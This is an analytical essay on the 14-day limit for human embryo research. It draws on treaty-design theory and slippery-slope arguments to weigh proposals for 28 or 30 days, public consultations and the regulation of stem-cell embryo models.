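*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models when an escape clause helps. In each period, a government sees how much it would gain politically by protecting its own industry. It can keep its promise, use the clause and accept a penalty, or cheat, in which case the other country stops cooperating for good. If future cooperation is worth 10, the government's best choice depends on the size of the penalty.

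| Penalty for using the clause | Gain from protection is 2 | Gain is 7 | Gain is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |
| 4 | Keeps its promise | Escapes, then returns | Escapes, then returns |
| 12 | Keeps its promise | Keeps its promise | Cheats, and cooperation ends |

With no penalty, governments use the clause whenever they feel any pressure, so the agreement doesn't restrain them. With a penalty of 12, the agreement looks strict but collapses the first time the pressure is severe. A penalty of 4 allows some lapses and keeps both countries in the agreement. They also have a reason to pay it voluntarily, because paying shows that they intend to return to compliance, but someone has to confirm that they have paid.

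Rosendorff and Milner also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach, because negotiators have less to fear from a bad bargain if they can suspend part of it later.

The history of the main postwar trade agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), gives the model some support. A country that used GATT's escape clause had to compensate the exporters it harmed or face retaliation. Governments invoked the clause only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used an easier route, duties on goods that foreign firms were allegedly selling at unfairly low prices, more than 2,000 times from 1970 onwards. Negotiators eventually decided that the escape clause was too burdensome, and took away exporters' right to retaliate during the first three years of each use.

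An agreement can restrain the use of an escape clause without requiring payment. The law professor Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, reviews research by Krzysztof Pelc, who found that compensation under GATT's escape clause had dwindled until it hardly mattered. Countries instead had to show that they met stated conditions, and other countries could challenge them, as happened when the United States imposed emergency steel tariffs in 2002. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) considers another possible restraint, a waiting period before a country can use the clause again.

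These restraints depend on someone being able to check. Helfer describes two studies of human rights treaties that let governments suspend certain rights in an emergency. Stable democracies with strong courts were the most likely to use these provisions and generally disclosed which rights they were suspending and for how long. Where courts were weak or voters could not easily remove their leaders, governments that suspended rights generally did not disclose which ones, and kept the suspensions in place for years. Helfer concludes that such clauses "appear to matter least where they are needed most". An AI company that could suspend its own safety commitment, and was the sole judge of whether it had good reason to, would face few consequences for doing so.

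The comparison with trade is also limited, because a government can lift an emergency tariff the following year but nobody can undo the birth of a child with edited genes. If crossing a red line once would do permanent harm, a temporary exemption may be no safer than abolishing the line.

### Agreeing in advance to look again

Parties can also agree to reconsider the rule itself after a set time, whereas an escape clause leaves it unchanged. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos modelled countries that expect to gain from an agreement but do not know how the gains will be divided. They learn this by living under the agreement, so the more uncertain they are at the start, the more they benefit from a fixed term followed by renegotiation. Renegotiation is less useful when outcomes vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, because the parties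 then learn little from experience.

Her case study is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years. Its members met in 1995 to decide its future and made it permanent. A planned review can therefore strengthen a commitment as well as loosen it.

Fixed terms are common. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's later book on treaty design, reports that in a random sample of international agreements, over 80% of those on economic matters and just over half of those on the environment had an end date. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, explains such terms as insurance against unpredictable events. Uncertainty is probably not the whole explanation, since *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that existing laws and institutions also significantly influence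 how long countries make their agreements last.

Rosendorff and Milner think that renegotiating a whole agreement is more burdensome than using an escape clause and less likely to succeed. Parties can also leave an agreement because of what they learn about it. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models agreements that favour one party, though neither knows which at first. Each party can leave at any time, and does so once it is sufficiently convinced that the agreement favours the other. Vague terms slow this discovery and make the agreement last longer, though sometimes longer than it should. The 14-day limit's headroom may have helped the limit last in a similar way, since for decades no scientist could tell exactly how much it would restrict their work.

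### Logical and empirical slopes

Not all slippery slope arguments are fallacies, though people often dismiss them as such. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, by Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, cites the philosopher Douglas Walton, who distinguished arguments based on vague boundaries, precedent and causes, as well as arguments that combine all three.

The logical argument from vague boundaries fails because many differences too small to matter can add up to one that does. The argument is that if day 15 is not importantly different from day 14, nor day 16 from day 15, then nobody who allows day 14 can object to day 200. By the same reasoning, children and adults would be no different, because nobody can name the moment at which a child becomes an adult. The argument would also count as heavily against the existing limit as against a new one.

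The logical argument from precedent is that the reason for allowing A is equally a reason for allowing B, so anyone who accepts A must accept B to be consistent. This is sometimes true, and then an opponent of B should dispute the reason itself. If there is a relevant difference between A and B, pointing it out answers the argument.

Empirical slippery slope arguments are predictions about what people will do. The philosopher Wibren van der Burg objected that people who trust their democracy should not worry, because "if we can stop now, we will be able to stop in the future". Volokh replies that "we" are not the same people on both occasions. People who support the first change but oppose the next may be outvoted later, even if they see a clear distinction between the two. This answers van der Burg's general objection, but anyone who predicts a slope still has to explain which mechanism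 is likely to operate in this case and why.

One kind of evidence that an earlier change made a later one easier is that people cite the first when they make the second. In *Baker v. State*, the Vermont Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples were entitled to the benefits of marriage. It reasoned in part that the state legislature had already allowed same-sex couples to adopt and had passed laws against discrimination and hate crimes. A newspaper had earlier called the idea that a hate crime law would lead to gay marriage "arrant nonsense". The court might have reached the same result without those laws. Many people also welcomed the ruling, so a slippery slope is not necessarily a bad thing. Citations would also miss a slope that worked by lowering costs. Once cameras are on the lamp posts, for example, further surveillance is cheaper, whether or not anyone cites the decision to install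 them.

The fact that one change followed another is only weak evidence that the first made the second easier. In 1993, an official of the health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, denied that its restrictions on cigarette machines were a slippery slope towards a total ban on smoking in public places. In 2000, the commission banned smoking in restaurants and taverns. The first measure may have helped bring about the second, but attitudes to smoking were changing across the country. A better test would compare how soon towns with and without earlier restrictions on cigarette machines banned smoking in restaurants. Shorter gaps between changes are also weak evidence, since a limit on research may change more often only because the science is moving faster.

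The reasons people give for moving a line can suggest whether it will move again, even before a second change occurs. "A few more days would teach us a great deal" is as good an argument on day 28 as on day 14, so it provides no stopping point. The argument that an embryo cannot yet feel pain, by contrast, applies only until the embryo can.

The following signs would suggest that a limit is on a slope:

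- People justify a later change by pointing to an earlier one, without new facts of their own.
- The gaps between changes get shorter, and faster science does not explain it.
- The reasons for the new limit would support any other limit equally well.
- The first change produced techniques, or a group with money at stake, that made the next change easier.
- People invest in work beyond the limit, or put off preparing to meet it, because they expect it to give way.
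- Those who use an exception pay nothing for it and decide for themselves whether they qualify.
- Places that never made the first change are slower to make the second, or never make it.

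## What happened when embryo culture reached the limit

On 4 May 2016, two teams reported growing human embryos in a dish for 12 to 13 days, almost twice as long as laboratories had usually managed. The 14-day limit could now restrict research for the first time.

### The two experiments

Embryologists knew little about the second week of development because the embryo spends it burrowing into the womb. Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz's laboratory at the University of Cambridge set out to make embryos implant in a dish, starting with mouse embryos. *Human embryos cultured in vitro to 14 days* (Morris, 2017) describes the method. By 2012, the laboratory had found that the culture medium needed serum from human umbilical cords, and that the embryos needed a collagen-coated gel of the right stiffness to attach to. About 80% of the mouse embryos attached, and around half of those took on the shape they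 would have had in the womb. The laboratory later managed without the gel and replaced the serum with a commercial substitute. It taught the procedure to a team at Rockefeller University in New York so that a second laboratory could try it on human embryos.

For *Self-organisation of the human embryo in the absence of maternal tissues* (2016), Shahbazi, Jedrusik and colleagues in Cambridge thawed spare embryos that patients had donated. They removed each embryo's outer shell, put the embryo in a dish and changed the medium after two days. By the end of day 7, the hollow embryo had collapsed and stuck to the dish, where it started to grow again. After four days, none of the 20 embryos grown at 5% oxygen, a level IVF clinics increasingly use, still had the cells that form the body. At 21% oxygen, about the level in air, 29 of 59 did. The team followed five embryos to day 12 or 13, and three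 developed correctly.

*Self-organization of the in vitro attached human embryo* (Deglincerti, Croft et al., 2016) describes a Rockefeller team's experiment with 91 embryos, 70% of which attached. Every other day, the team preserved some and stained them to see which kinds of cell had formed. Up to about day 12, the embryos passed the main landmarks of normal development without maternal tissue, which surprised the researchers. But the evidence for day 12 came from only two embryos, and their internal cavities had already begun to collapse. By day 14, the eight that remained no longer resembled embryos of that age in the womb in any way the team could interpret.

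Both teams wrote that they had stopped because of the internationally recognised limit. The American team's decision seems to be only weak evidence that a limit can restrain people without a criminal law behind it. The team had no statute like Britain's to obey and had paid for the work with private money, but it gave up very little by stopping because its cultures had already failed. The British team gave up more, since its embryos were still growing, but continuing past the limit would have been a crime. Neither experiment shows what scientists would do if they had a lot to gain and nobody could punish them. However, the Baker Institute's *Moving the Line?* reports that US scientists are reluctant in practice to violate the guideline.

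### The first calls for a review

*Nature* published the Rockefeller paper with a commentary by Insoo Hyun, a bioethicist, Amy Wilkerson, a research administrator, and Josephine Johnston of The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. According to The Hastings Center's *Call to Revisit a “Line in the Sand” Limiting Human Embryo Research*, they argued that the 14-day limit was a policy tool for making room for research while accommodating people with very different moral views, and that it had never marked the point at which an embryo acquires moral status. Because such a tool can go out of date, they wanted a review of whether it still served both purposes. Johnston added that a review need not end in overturning the limit.

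Wilkerson worked at Rockefeller, and the Rockefeller paper acknowledges her support. Her argument doesn't depend on where she worked, but the first prominent call for a review came partly from the institution that had just reached the limit.

BioEdge reported that the philosopher John Harris wanted to extend the limit by a week, to 21 days. Most official bodies were more cautious. The Center for Genetics and Society's *On the 14-Day Rule and Other Limits* notes that the ISSCR issued new guidelines within days of the experiments and kept firmly to 14 days. The same article quotes Henry Greely, who later proposed a longer limit, as saying "I don't know where you stop", although he was sure he would object to experiments on a 20-week fetus.

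The Nuffield Council on Bioethics held a workshop to decide whether the question deserved a bigger study. The Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views* reports that participants thought longer culture could bring significant benefits but found no particular reason to expect rapid progress. The Council's former chair, Jonathan Montgomery, thought Parliament was unlikely to change the law without a much clearer scientific case.

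### The ISSCR drops its limit

Before the ISSCR revised its guidelines in 2021, Hyun and several colleagues had proposed moving past day 14 in small, measured steps, with six principles for judging whether to take each one. BioEdge quotes their view that an incremental approach was "our only path forward". The new guidelines went further. Subbaraman (2021), in *Limit on lab-grown human embryos dropped by stem-cell body*, reported that the society dropped its limit without setting a new one. Scientists who wanted to go beyond two weeks would submit their project to several phases of review, and the reviewers would decide when the experiment had to stop.

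This has a practical advantage over any fixed number because reviewers can hold each project to the time it needs, which might be only two or three extra days for a study of how the primitive streak forms. But nothing in the guidelines would stop a committee from approving 40 days, or 60. A letter to *Nature*, excerpted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *ISSCR*, called having no limit "a grave omission", although it accepted that a new one would be hard to define and defend. It argued that at some stage a developing embryo should no longer be a subject of research, and that scientists should reassure the public that they accept this even if they disagree about when.

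Some ISSCR members were uneasy too. In *Weekly reads*, a column on the stem-cell blog The Niche, a long-standing member writes that leaving things open-ended "seemed unnecessarily risky to me" and still does.

The change affected what scientists could do less than its publicity suggested. National laws stayed the same, so the new guidelines mattered most where the limit was enforced mainly by professional rules.

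### Why the new proposals cluster around four weeks

Every major proposal since 2021 has brought back a time limit on embryo culture. Bristows' *Human embryo research* reports that the Health Council of the Netherlands recommended 28 days in 2023. The HFEA did the same in 2024, and a group of experts published a plan in *Nature* for reaching 28 days. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics settled on 30 days in December 2026.

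| Proposal | Latest day allowed | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Harris, 2016 | 21 | One more week |
| ISSCR, 2021 | No maximum | Reviewers set a stopping point for each project |
| Greely, 2022 | About 28 to 35 | The limit lasts as long as researchers have few other sources of embryos |
| Health Council of the Netherlands, 2023 | 28 | Replaces the 14-day limit |
| HFEA, 2024 | 28 | Researchers apply case by case to go past day 14 |
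| *Nature* group | 28, or closure of the neural tube | A new fixed limit, with ethical oversight |
| Nuffield Council on Bioethics, 2026 | 30 | Each project past day 14 also has its own enforceable limit |

The HFEA and Nuffield plans combine the ISSCR's case-by-case review with an upper limit that no project could exceed, however strong its justification.

*Weekly reads* quotes the *Nature* group's three reasons for stopping at 28 days. The first is that the closure of the neural tube is a clear stopping point, which would make oversight easier. The tube forms when a flat sheet of cells rolls up and seals, and it later becomes the brain and spinal cord. The second reason is that scientists can get much more donated tissue from terminated pregnancies after 28 days. The third is that the body plan is largely set by then. Many organs develop fairly independently from that point, so scientists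 can study them in donated tissue without a whole embryo.

The last two reasons amount to a test of necessity, under which scientists may grow embryos only through the period of development for which they have no good substitute. Greely had already proposed a limit based on this test in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*. He puts the period at the first four or five weeks after fertilisation, when miscarried or aborted embryos are very hard to obtain. His limit depends mainly on research needs and much less on the embryo's development.

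This is a better basis for a limit than curiosity, because the need for laboratory embryos falls as other tissue becomes available. But it doesn't explain why experimenting on a 28-day embryo is permissible. People who think that moral status grows with development will want to know what the embryo is like at that age. *Weekly reads* estimates that a heartbeat would probably appear around day 20 or 21, and points out that a 28-day embryo looks much more recognisable than a 14-day one. The supply of tissue can also change. If fewer women donated tissue, or donated it only later in pregnancy, the same reasoning would support a longer limit even though the embryos themselves were no different.

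The Nuffield Council on Bioethics explains that a 30-day limit would give researchers more scope to study the closure of the neural tube and the beginnings of organs. The *Nature* group treats the tube's closure as the signal to stop, while the Council considers it worth studying, which probably explains the two extra days. Embryos develop at different speeds, so a scientist who had to stop at day 28 might lose some of them just before the event being studied.

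Whatever new limit Parliament chose, it would also have to remove or change the Act's reference to the primitive streak. Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, confirmed this at the conference where the HFEA announced its recommendation, according to PET (2024), the charity that hosted the event. If Parliament replaced "14" with "28" and changed nothing else, scientists would still have to stop when the streak appeared, at about two weeks. An extension therefore means dropping the one landmark that tied the original limit to the embryo's development.

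It would also restore some distance between the limit and what scientists can do. *Modeling Post-Implantation Mammalian Embryogenesis Using Advanced In Vitro Systems*, a January 2026 review, credits a later three-dimensional culture method with improving the survival rate to 23.4%. The Nuffield Council describes research beyond day 14 as looking "increasingly feasible", which is a weaker claim than saying that anyone can keep an embryo developing normally to day 30. Parliament would again be setting a limit before scientists could reach it, and might again find agreement easier for that reason.

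### What the public was asked

Warnock doubted that scientific evidence alone could ever change the limit, so supporters of an extension have run two large public consultations.

The first took place in 2023 as part of the Human Developmental Biology Initiative, a research programme funded by the Wellcome Trust. BBC Science Focus reports that 70 people, chosen to broadly reflect the UK population, spent 15 hours on the subject. They met scientists, ethicists, policymakers and people with personal experience of matters such as donating embryos. Most came to support extending or modifying the limit in some way, provided regulation was robust and respected the embryo. They also worried that changing the rules might lead to the genetic engineering of people.

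BBC Science Focus introduced the results by saying that the public had backed an extension, which overstates them. Seventy people who spent 15 hours with experts can show what members of the public might think after learning about the subject, but most voters will never get that preparation. The exercise was also part of a programme whose scientists stood to benefit from an extension. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist who co-chaired its oversight group, said more cautiously that there was not yet "any mandate to make a change", though he thought the findings gave a strong pointer.

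The Nuffield Council commissioned the second exercise with Sciencewise, a public body that funds such dialogues. Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025) describes the exercise's two parts. In the first, 129 people from 21 groups held discussions that community organisations helped to run. Many had relevant personal experience or came from groups that policy debates often leave out. In the second, a Citizens' Summit of about 100 people met six times in February and March 2026. They heard from specialists in science, ethics, law, regulation and faith, and listened to audio dramas set in possible futures.

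The organisers presented three options, which were to keep the limit, move it to a new fixed point or replace it with case-by-case decisions. They did not ask anyone to vote. At the end, the summit agreed on five principles to guide any future review:

- There should be a fixed limit, although people disagreed about where.
- Research should have a clear scientific justification or a potential public benefit.
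- Oversight should be strong and open, with diverse people making the decisions.
- Patients who might donate embryos should get better information, and more of them should get the chance.
- The rules should be stable but able to respond to major scientific developments.

Participants also treated sentience and the ability to feel pain as a line that research should not cross.

These findings count against the ISSCR's approach, since most people wanted a fixed limit in law. They give much less support to a limit of 30 days, because someone who wanted to keep the limit at 14 days, or extend it to 28, could also have accepted all five principles. The Council's working group chose the number after weighing the dialogue alongside ethical, scientific and legal evidence.

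Right to Life UK, a campaign group, objected that the summit had never voted on a 30-day limit and that the plan therefore had no public mandate. Its statement, carried by LifeNews' *UK Scientists Want to Kill Unborn Babies With Beating Hearts* (2026), also quoted the Council's acknowledgement in its own report that many participants saw the 14-day limit as a strong basis for public acceptance of the research.

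Right to Life UK prefers different figures, from an HFEA consultation on changing fertility law. Of 4,563 members of the public who answered one question, 4,429 (97%) were opposed. But the question was about an HFEA proposal to make the Act easier to amend through secondary legislation, which ministers draft and Parliament approves without passing a new Act. The HFEA gave a longer limit on embryo research as one example of what this might allow. People also chose whether to respond, so a campaign could easily affect the total. By Right to Life UK's own count, only 91 (12%) of the other 782 answers to this question, from organisations and other interested people, were opposed. A gap this large suggests that each figure mostly reflects who decided to take part.

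Opinion polls avoid this problem by choosing their respondents, but they have to ask people who may never have thought about the subject. In the 2017 YouGov poll, nearly half favoured a 28-day limit and almost a quarter did not know. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Norah Fogarty, a biologist at King's College London, cites a 2026 Ipsos poll as showing public support for human embryo research, but people who support the research could still want it to stop at day 14.

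The dialogues and polls suggest that an extension would not outrage most of the British public and that people want some kind of limit, but they don't show that the public has chosen a specific one.

### The case for keeping 14 days

The most determined defenders of the limit never thought it was right. Scientific American's *Ethical Guidelines on Lab-Grown Embryos Beg for Revamping, Scientists Say* reports that Tadeusz Pacholczyk, of the National Catholic Bioethics Center in Philadelphia, considers any research on embryos unethical, whatever the 14-day rule allows. The National Catholic Register's *The 14 day rule for embryos is an offense to humanity* makes the same point in its title. People who hold this view oppose moving the limit from day 14 to day 30 for the same reason they would oppose moving it from day 7 to day 14.

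Other arguments for 14 days appeal to people who accept embryo research. *Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule* credits the rule's success to its clarity, its stability and the public trust it has earned, and urges care in making any change. Some of the summit's participants said much the same. If people tolerate embryo research because scientists promised to stop at a certain point, moving that point could make them less tolerant. *Weekly reads* finds the case for 28 days fairly solid but raises this concern about the United States, where a ban on federal funding for embryonic stem cell research already looked very possible.

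Supporters of an extension can reply that people trust the inspections, the licences and the existence of a firm limit, and would still trust them if the limit were 30 days. The summit's first principle is consistent with this reply. But there is little evidence either way, because the system people trust has always had a 14-day limit. Testing whether their trust depends on that number would require surveys from before and after a country changed its limit.

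#### Was it ever a moral limit?

Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, pointed out to the Science Media Centre that the limit hardly restricted scientists when Parliament adopted it, and that they began calling for an extension once they came close to reaching it. She suspects that the limit may never have been a moral constraint, and was perhaps "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept".

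Smajdor's history is largely right, and supporters of an extension agree with much of it. Hyun, Wilkerson and Johnston also described the limit as a political settlement. They concluded that people could revise it when circumstances changed, whereas Smajdor concludes that the public should be suspicious when told that the revision is ethical.

However, the timing is less damning than it looks. People rarely reopen a rule that affects no one, so most reviews will begin when a rule starts to matter, whether or not it is a good rule. Some of those who advised Warnock's committee had also suggested stopping points in the third and fourth weeks, decades before any scientist could have used the extra time. The limit has also had a practical effect since 2016. British scientists have had a reason to cross it, and those who want it changed have been asking Parliament to change it. The Nuffield Council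 did not recommend an extension when it first looked at the question, although the limit had just come within reach.

Smajdor's suspicion would be much harder to answer if the same thing happened again. Suppose Parliament adopts a 30-day limit, scientists learn to grow embryos for 29 days, and new reports then find a strong case for 45. Nobody could then reasonably say that the limit had been a considered judgement about what embryos are owed.

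#### The promises

Smajdor also objects to how supporters describe the benefits. Scientists once told the public that embryonic stem cells would bring cures for all kinds of diseases, and decades later, she says, those claims seem exaggerated. Members of the same profession, who would gain most directly from an extension, now tell the public about its benefits.

Michael Robinson, who runs the Society for the Protection of Unborn Children, makes the complaint more strongly in LifeNews' *British Scientists Want to Create More Human-Animal Embryos for Experimentation* (2026). He says embryo research has produced none of the treatments for genetic disease that its advocates claimed it would, and has turned instead to detecting and discarding embryos with disabilities. He argues that, before asking for more time, scientists should explain why 36 years of research "failed to deliver the miracle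 cures that were promised".

Scientists reply that some questions can only be answered by observing embryos directly. Fogarty argues that to help with miscarriage, stillbirth and congenital conditions, researchers need to study the stages at which these arise. Morris estimates that 60–70% of all embryos die before or during early pregnancy, largely because of defects in development. Lovell-Badge says that scientists still know very little about the period between days 14 and 30, when the embryo acquires its pattern and organs such as the heart begin to form.

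This answers only part of the objection. Watching the neural tube close may be necessary for preventing spina bifida, a condition in which the spine does not form properly, but it might not be enough. Many of the losses that Morris counts also happen before a woman knows she is pregnant, and some of those fall in the two weeks that scientists are already allowed to study. Supporters can reasonably promise knowledge, but when they promise fewer miscarriages, they are making the kind of forecast that Smajdor says has gone wrong before.

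She is also right that the people making these forecasts have an interest in the outcome. Fogarty co-wrote the 2016 Cambridge paper, and Lovell-Badge helped to oversee the programme that ran the first public dialogue. But experts on growing human embryos who have no such connection would be hard to find, so excluding those who do could leave nobody who understands the science. It would be more practical to have someone outside the field compare what was promised under earlier licences with what came of them. Robinson and Smajdor could then argue with the supporters about results.

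The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' independence matters because it does not culture embryos itself. Critics may still point out that in a briefing for a debate in June 2026 it described its aim as providing evidence on the options and "not to advocate for a particular outcome", yet six months later it recommended a specific limit. A review can honestly begin without a preferred answer and end with one, but readers who expected a neutral account of the options got a recommendation instead.

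### Is the limit on a slope?

Britain's limit has not changed since 1990, so there are no intervals between changes to measure. The maximums in official and academic proposals have risen since 2016, from 21 days to 28 or 30, but this may not be the start of a slide. The proposals came from different people with different reasons, and Greely's proposal of four or five weeks came before the recent cluster at 28 days. The later proposals also have not relied on the earlier ones as precedents. The Nuffield Council mentions other calls for a review, including the HFEA's, but defends 30 days with its own arguments.

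Of those grounds, the argument from the supply of donated tissue has a natural end, because it weakens as tissue gets easier to find. The argument that scientists need to see into a "black box" does not end at day 30. BBC Science Focus describes the box as running from day 14 to day 35, so a 30-day limit would leave the last five days unobserved, and someone could use the same argument to ask for them. The participants' objection to research on an embryo that can feel pain would eventually stop further extensions, but perhaps long after day 30.

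Since 1990, Parliament has also allowed scientists to create embryos that combine human and animal genetic material, under licence and with the same 14-day limit. In his statement, Robinson complains that the limit helped make this permissible and that scientists now want to extend it. If he is right that the limit helped, then a fixed limit can make other changes easier, because politicians can point to it as proof that research remains under control. An extension would apply to a wider range of embryos than Warnock's committee had in mind.

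The proposed licence conditions point the other way, since the HFEA, and not the scientist, would decide how long each project could run.

The HFEA's earlier idea of changing the Act through secondary legislation is the part of the debate most likely to create a slippery slope. The need for a new Act has kept proposals waiting for years. If ministers could change the limit by regulation, the second extension would take much less effort than the first. Some flexibility would still be useful, and the summit's participants wanted rules that could respond to new science, especially to evidence of earlier sentience. Parliament could provide for this by letting ministers shorten the limit by regulation, while reserving to itself the power to lengthen it.

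### The law as it stands

The UK's limit is unchanged, since neither the HFEA's recommendation nor the Nuffield Council's has any legal force.

BBC Science Focus reports that Japan and the Netherlands are among the other countries that have stayed at 14 days, and that Germany and Russia allow no research on human embryos. France is due to revise its bioethics law, and *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) considers what the revision might mean for research on embryos, stem cells and the embryo-like structures that scientists now grow from them.

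## Embryo models that fall outside the legal definition

The 14-day limit will probably not apply to the embryo-like structures that scientists now grow from stem cells, without fertilising an egg, whether Parliament keeps the limit or extends it. The more closely these embryo models resemble embryos, the more scientists can learn from them about stages of development that the limit prevents them from studying in real embryos, and the harder it becomes to justify excluding the models from the limit.

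### How scientists grow them

Pluripotent stem cells can turn into any kind of cell in the body. Scientists take them from blastocysts or make them by reprogramming adult cells such as skin cells, and both kinds multiply indefinitely in a dish (Martinez Arias, Rivron and colleagues, *Human stem cell-based embryo models*, 2026). One cell line can therefore supply thousands of models, while donated embryos are scarce.

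*Complete human day 14 post-implantation embryo models from naive ES cells* (Oldak, Wildschutz and colleagues, 2023) describes how Jacob Hanna's laboratory at the Weizmann Institute in Israel made one of the most advanced models. The team divided human embryonic stem cells into three batches, without altering their genes. It left the first untreated, to form the body. Over three days, it pushed the second towards the yolk sac and other supporting tissues, and the third towards the trophoblast, the outer layer that helps form the placenta. It then mixed the three batches in clumps of about 120 cells, of which 72 were trophoblast-like. Three days later, it moved the clumps to a shaking platform so that they would not stick to the dish.

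The clumps then organised themselves. Eight days after mixing, the best ones contained an amniotic cavity, a yolk sac, a connecting stalk and a two-layered disc like the one that becomes the body. The trophoblast-like cells around these structures released the hormone that pregnancy tests detect. When the team left these cells out, neither the disc nor the yolk sac formed properly.

On day 6, only 1.64% of clumps from one cell line and 1.09% from another had the right organisation. By day 8 the success rate was 0.42%, or about one clump in 240, and for a third cell line it was only 0.08%. Models in the same batch could be up to two days apart in development. The paper's title calls them "complete", meaning that they had nearly all the main tissues in the right places, but according to its methods section, they lacked some features of a 14-day embryo. They had also not completed gastrulation.

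Other teams published models of the same period that year. Weatherbee, Gantner and colleagues' *Pluripotent stem cell-derived model of the post-implantation human embryo* (2023) describes one from Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz's laboratory. Lin and Sigal's *Human embryo models* (2023) reviews that model with two others and treats all three as mirroring embryos after implantation. But Oldak and colleagues argued that two rival models, which appeared while their own paper was under review, lacked essential tissues, including trophoblast, and did not deserve to be called embryo models. Because scientists don't share a definition of "embryo model", regulators who want to control such models can't simply adopt one from them.

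### Why the 14-day limit misses them

The British Act applies to "a live human embryo" but barely defines the term. The *Code of Practice* (2024), produced by the University of Cambridge research centre Cambridge Reproduction and the charity PET, explains how a court might decide whether an embryo model qualifies. In 2003 the UK's highest court considered whether an earlier version of the Act covered cloned embryos, and its judges gave different reasons for their answer. Lord Millett emphasised that an embryo can become a fetus and eventually a child. On that reasoning, a model that cannot develop into a child is not an embryo. Other judges emphasised that Parliament had meant to regulate embryology comprehensively, which might bring a model under the Act whatever its potential.

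The Code concludes that a court would probably find that today's models are not embryos. If so, scientists need no HFEA licence to grow them and may keep them past day 14. The Act's ban on placing an unapproved embryo in a woman would not strictly apply to them either, although anyone who placed a model in a woman could be guilty of another crime, such as battery.

Ministers could use their power to widen the definition of an embryo, but the day count would still not work well. Hanna's models resembled 13- to 14-day embryos eight days after the team mixed the cells, which was 11 days after it began treating them. Counting 14 days from either date would give scientists another three or six days with a structure that already looked two weeks old. Other models start at other stages and develop at other speeds, so no single correction would work for all of them.

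The Act's other test, the appearance of the primitive streak, doesn't depend on a starting date, but it works only if the model forms a streak.

### The warning in 2017

Aach, Lunshof and colleagues (2017), in *Addressing the ethical issues raised by synthetic human entities with embryo-like features*, predicted this problem six years before Hanna's models. They had noticed that when Aryeh Warmflash's team grew human stem cells in small patterned colonies and treated them with a signalling protein, the colonies formed a primitive streak that was circular, to fit the pattern, instead of a line as in an embryo. If stem cells could adapt this readily to an artificial shape, scientists might also get them to reach later stages by a route that no embryo takes. For example, scientists could print the three cell layers that gastrulation normally produces and let a nervous system develop from them,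 without a streak ever forming.

The group had already encountered this gap in its own laboratory at Harvard. In 2011 it injected human stem cells into mouse embryos stripped of their own cells, hoping that the remaining scaffold would direct the human cells to form many tissues at once. The researchers then realised that the experiment might produce a primitive brain nourished by a beating heart. They consulted their institution's oversight committee, which studied the experiment carefully and found that it broke no existing guideline. They stopped largely because they could not get nutrients into the scaffold.

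Aach and colleagues compared the 14-day limit to a stop sign on a highway. It works for embryos because they all develop through the same stages, but embryo models can bypass the stage at which the limit applies. Moving the limit to day 28 would not solve this. They proposed basing limits directly on features that give an entity moral status, which they compared to building a fence around the places nobody should enter. If the concern is pain, the limit should be the nerve structures needed to feel it, however the model came to have them. Such a limit could include a safety margin, for instance by requiring that at least two kinds of neuron in the pain pathway be missing or not working.

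The group did not claim to know where the limits should be, so it asked for a broad inquiry first and a commission to write the limits later. Scientists are unsure which structures an embryo needs to feel pain, and a model might feel it with only part of the normal pathway. Engineers could also produce combinations that never occur in nature, such as a beating heart with a brain incapable of sensation, and most moral traditions have no settled view on these.

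Their proposal also depends on what the 14-day limit was for. They treat preventing pain as its main purpose, but Warnock's committee had other reasons too, including the argument about individuality. By the group's own figures, the structures needed for pain take about 20 weeks to develop, so a limit based only on pain would let scientists grow a model far beyond the stage at which they must destroy an embryo. Someone who thinks that moral status grows gradually would have little reason to accept that.

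### Redefining the embryo

Some countries define an embryo by what it could become. The Dutch Embryo Act covers a cell or connected group of cells with the capacity to grow into a human being, regardless of how anyone made it. Nobody can ethically test for this capacity by experiment. *Beyond integration*, a 2026 review, points out that the direct test would be to transfer a human model to a uterus, and that scientists have no consistent alternative. Some evidence comes from animal blastoids, which imitate the blastocyst and have shown only limited development after transfer in several species. But implantation and placenta formation differ between species, so neither success nor failure in a monkey would show whether a human model has this capacity.

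Australia's statute requires less developmental potential. Besides fertilised eggs, it covers entities created by any other process that could develop at least to the stage when the primitive streak appears. Particle.news' *ISSCR Issues Updated Guidelines to Regulate Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models* reports that Australia now treats blastocyst-like structures (blastoids) as embryos. This brings blastoids under control early, but it also restricts work on structures that may never be able to develop much further. A model engineered to bypass the primitive streak would be harder to classify, because the definition still relies on a stage of normal development.

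Martinez Arias and colleagues define an embryo by its origin, as the early stages that follow fertilisation or an equivalent process such as cloning. On a strict reading, no stem-cell model could qualify, however closely it resembled an embryo. Several of the scientists who signed the paper, including Hanna, make these models, and the definition suits them. The difficulty, according to *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research*, is that some researchers are aiming for a model indistinguishable from an embryo except by its history. BMJ's *When embryo-likeness has moral consequences* (2026) argues that two entities with the same morally relevant features have the same moral status, so nobody should treat one as "morally lighter" because it is called a model. On this view, the law may still regulate them differently, but it needs a reason other than the name.

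In 2023, an advisory council of France's biomedicine agency suggested regulating embryo models less strictly than embryos but more strictly than ordinary stem cells. Legislators could act on this suggestion in the coming revision of the country's bioethics law, which Willows previews.

### Review without a common limit

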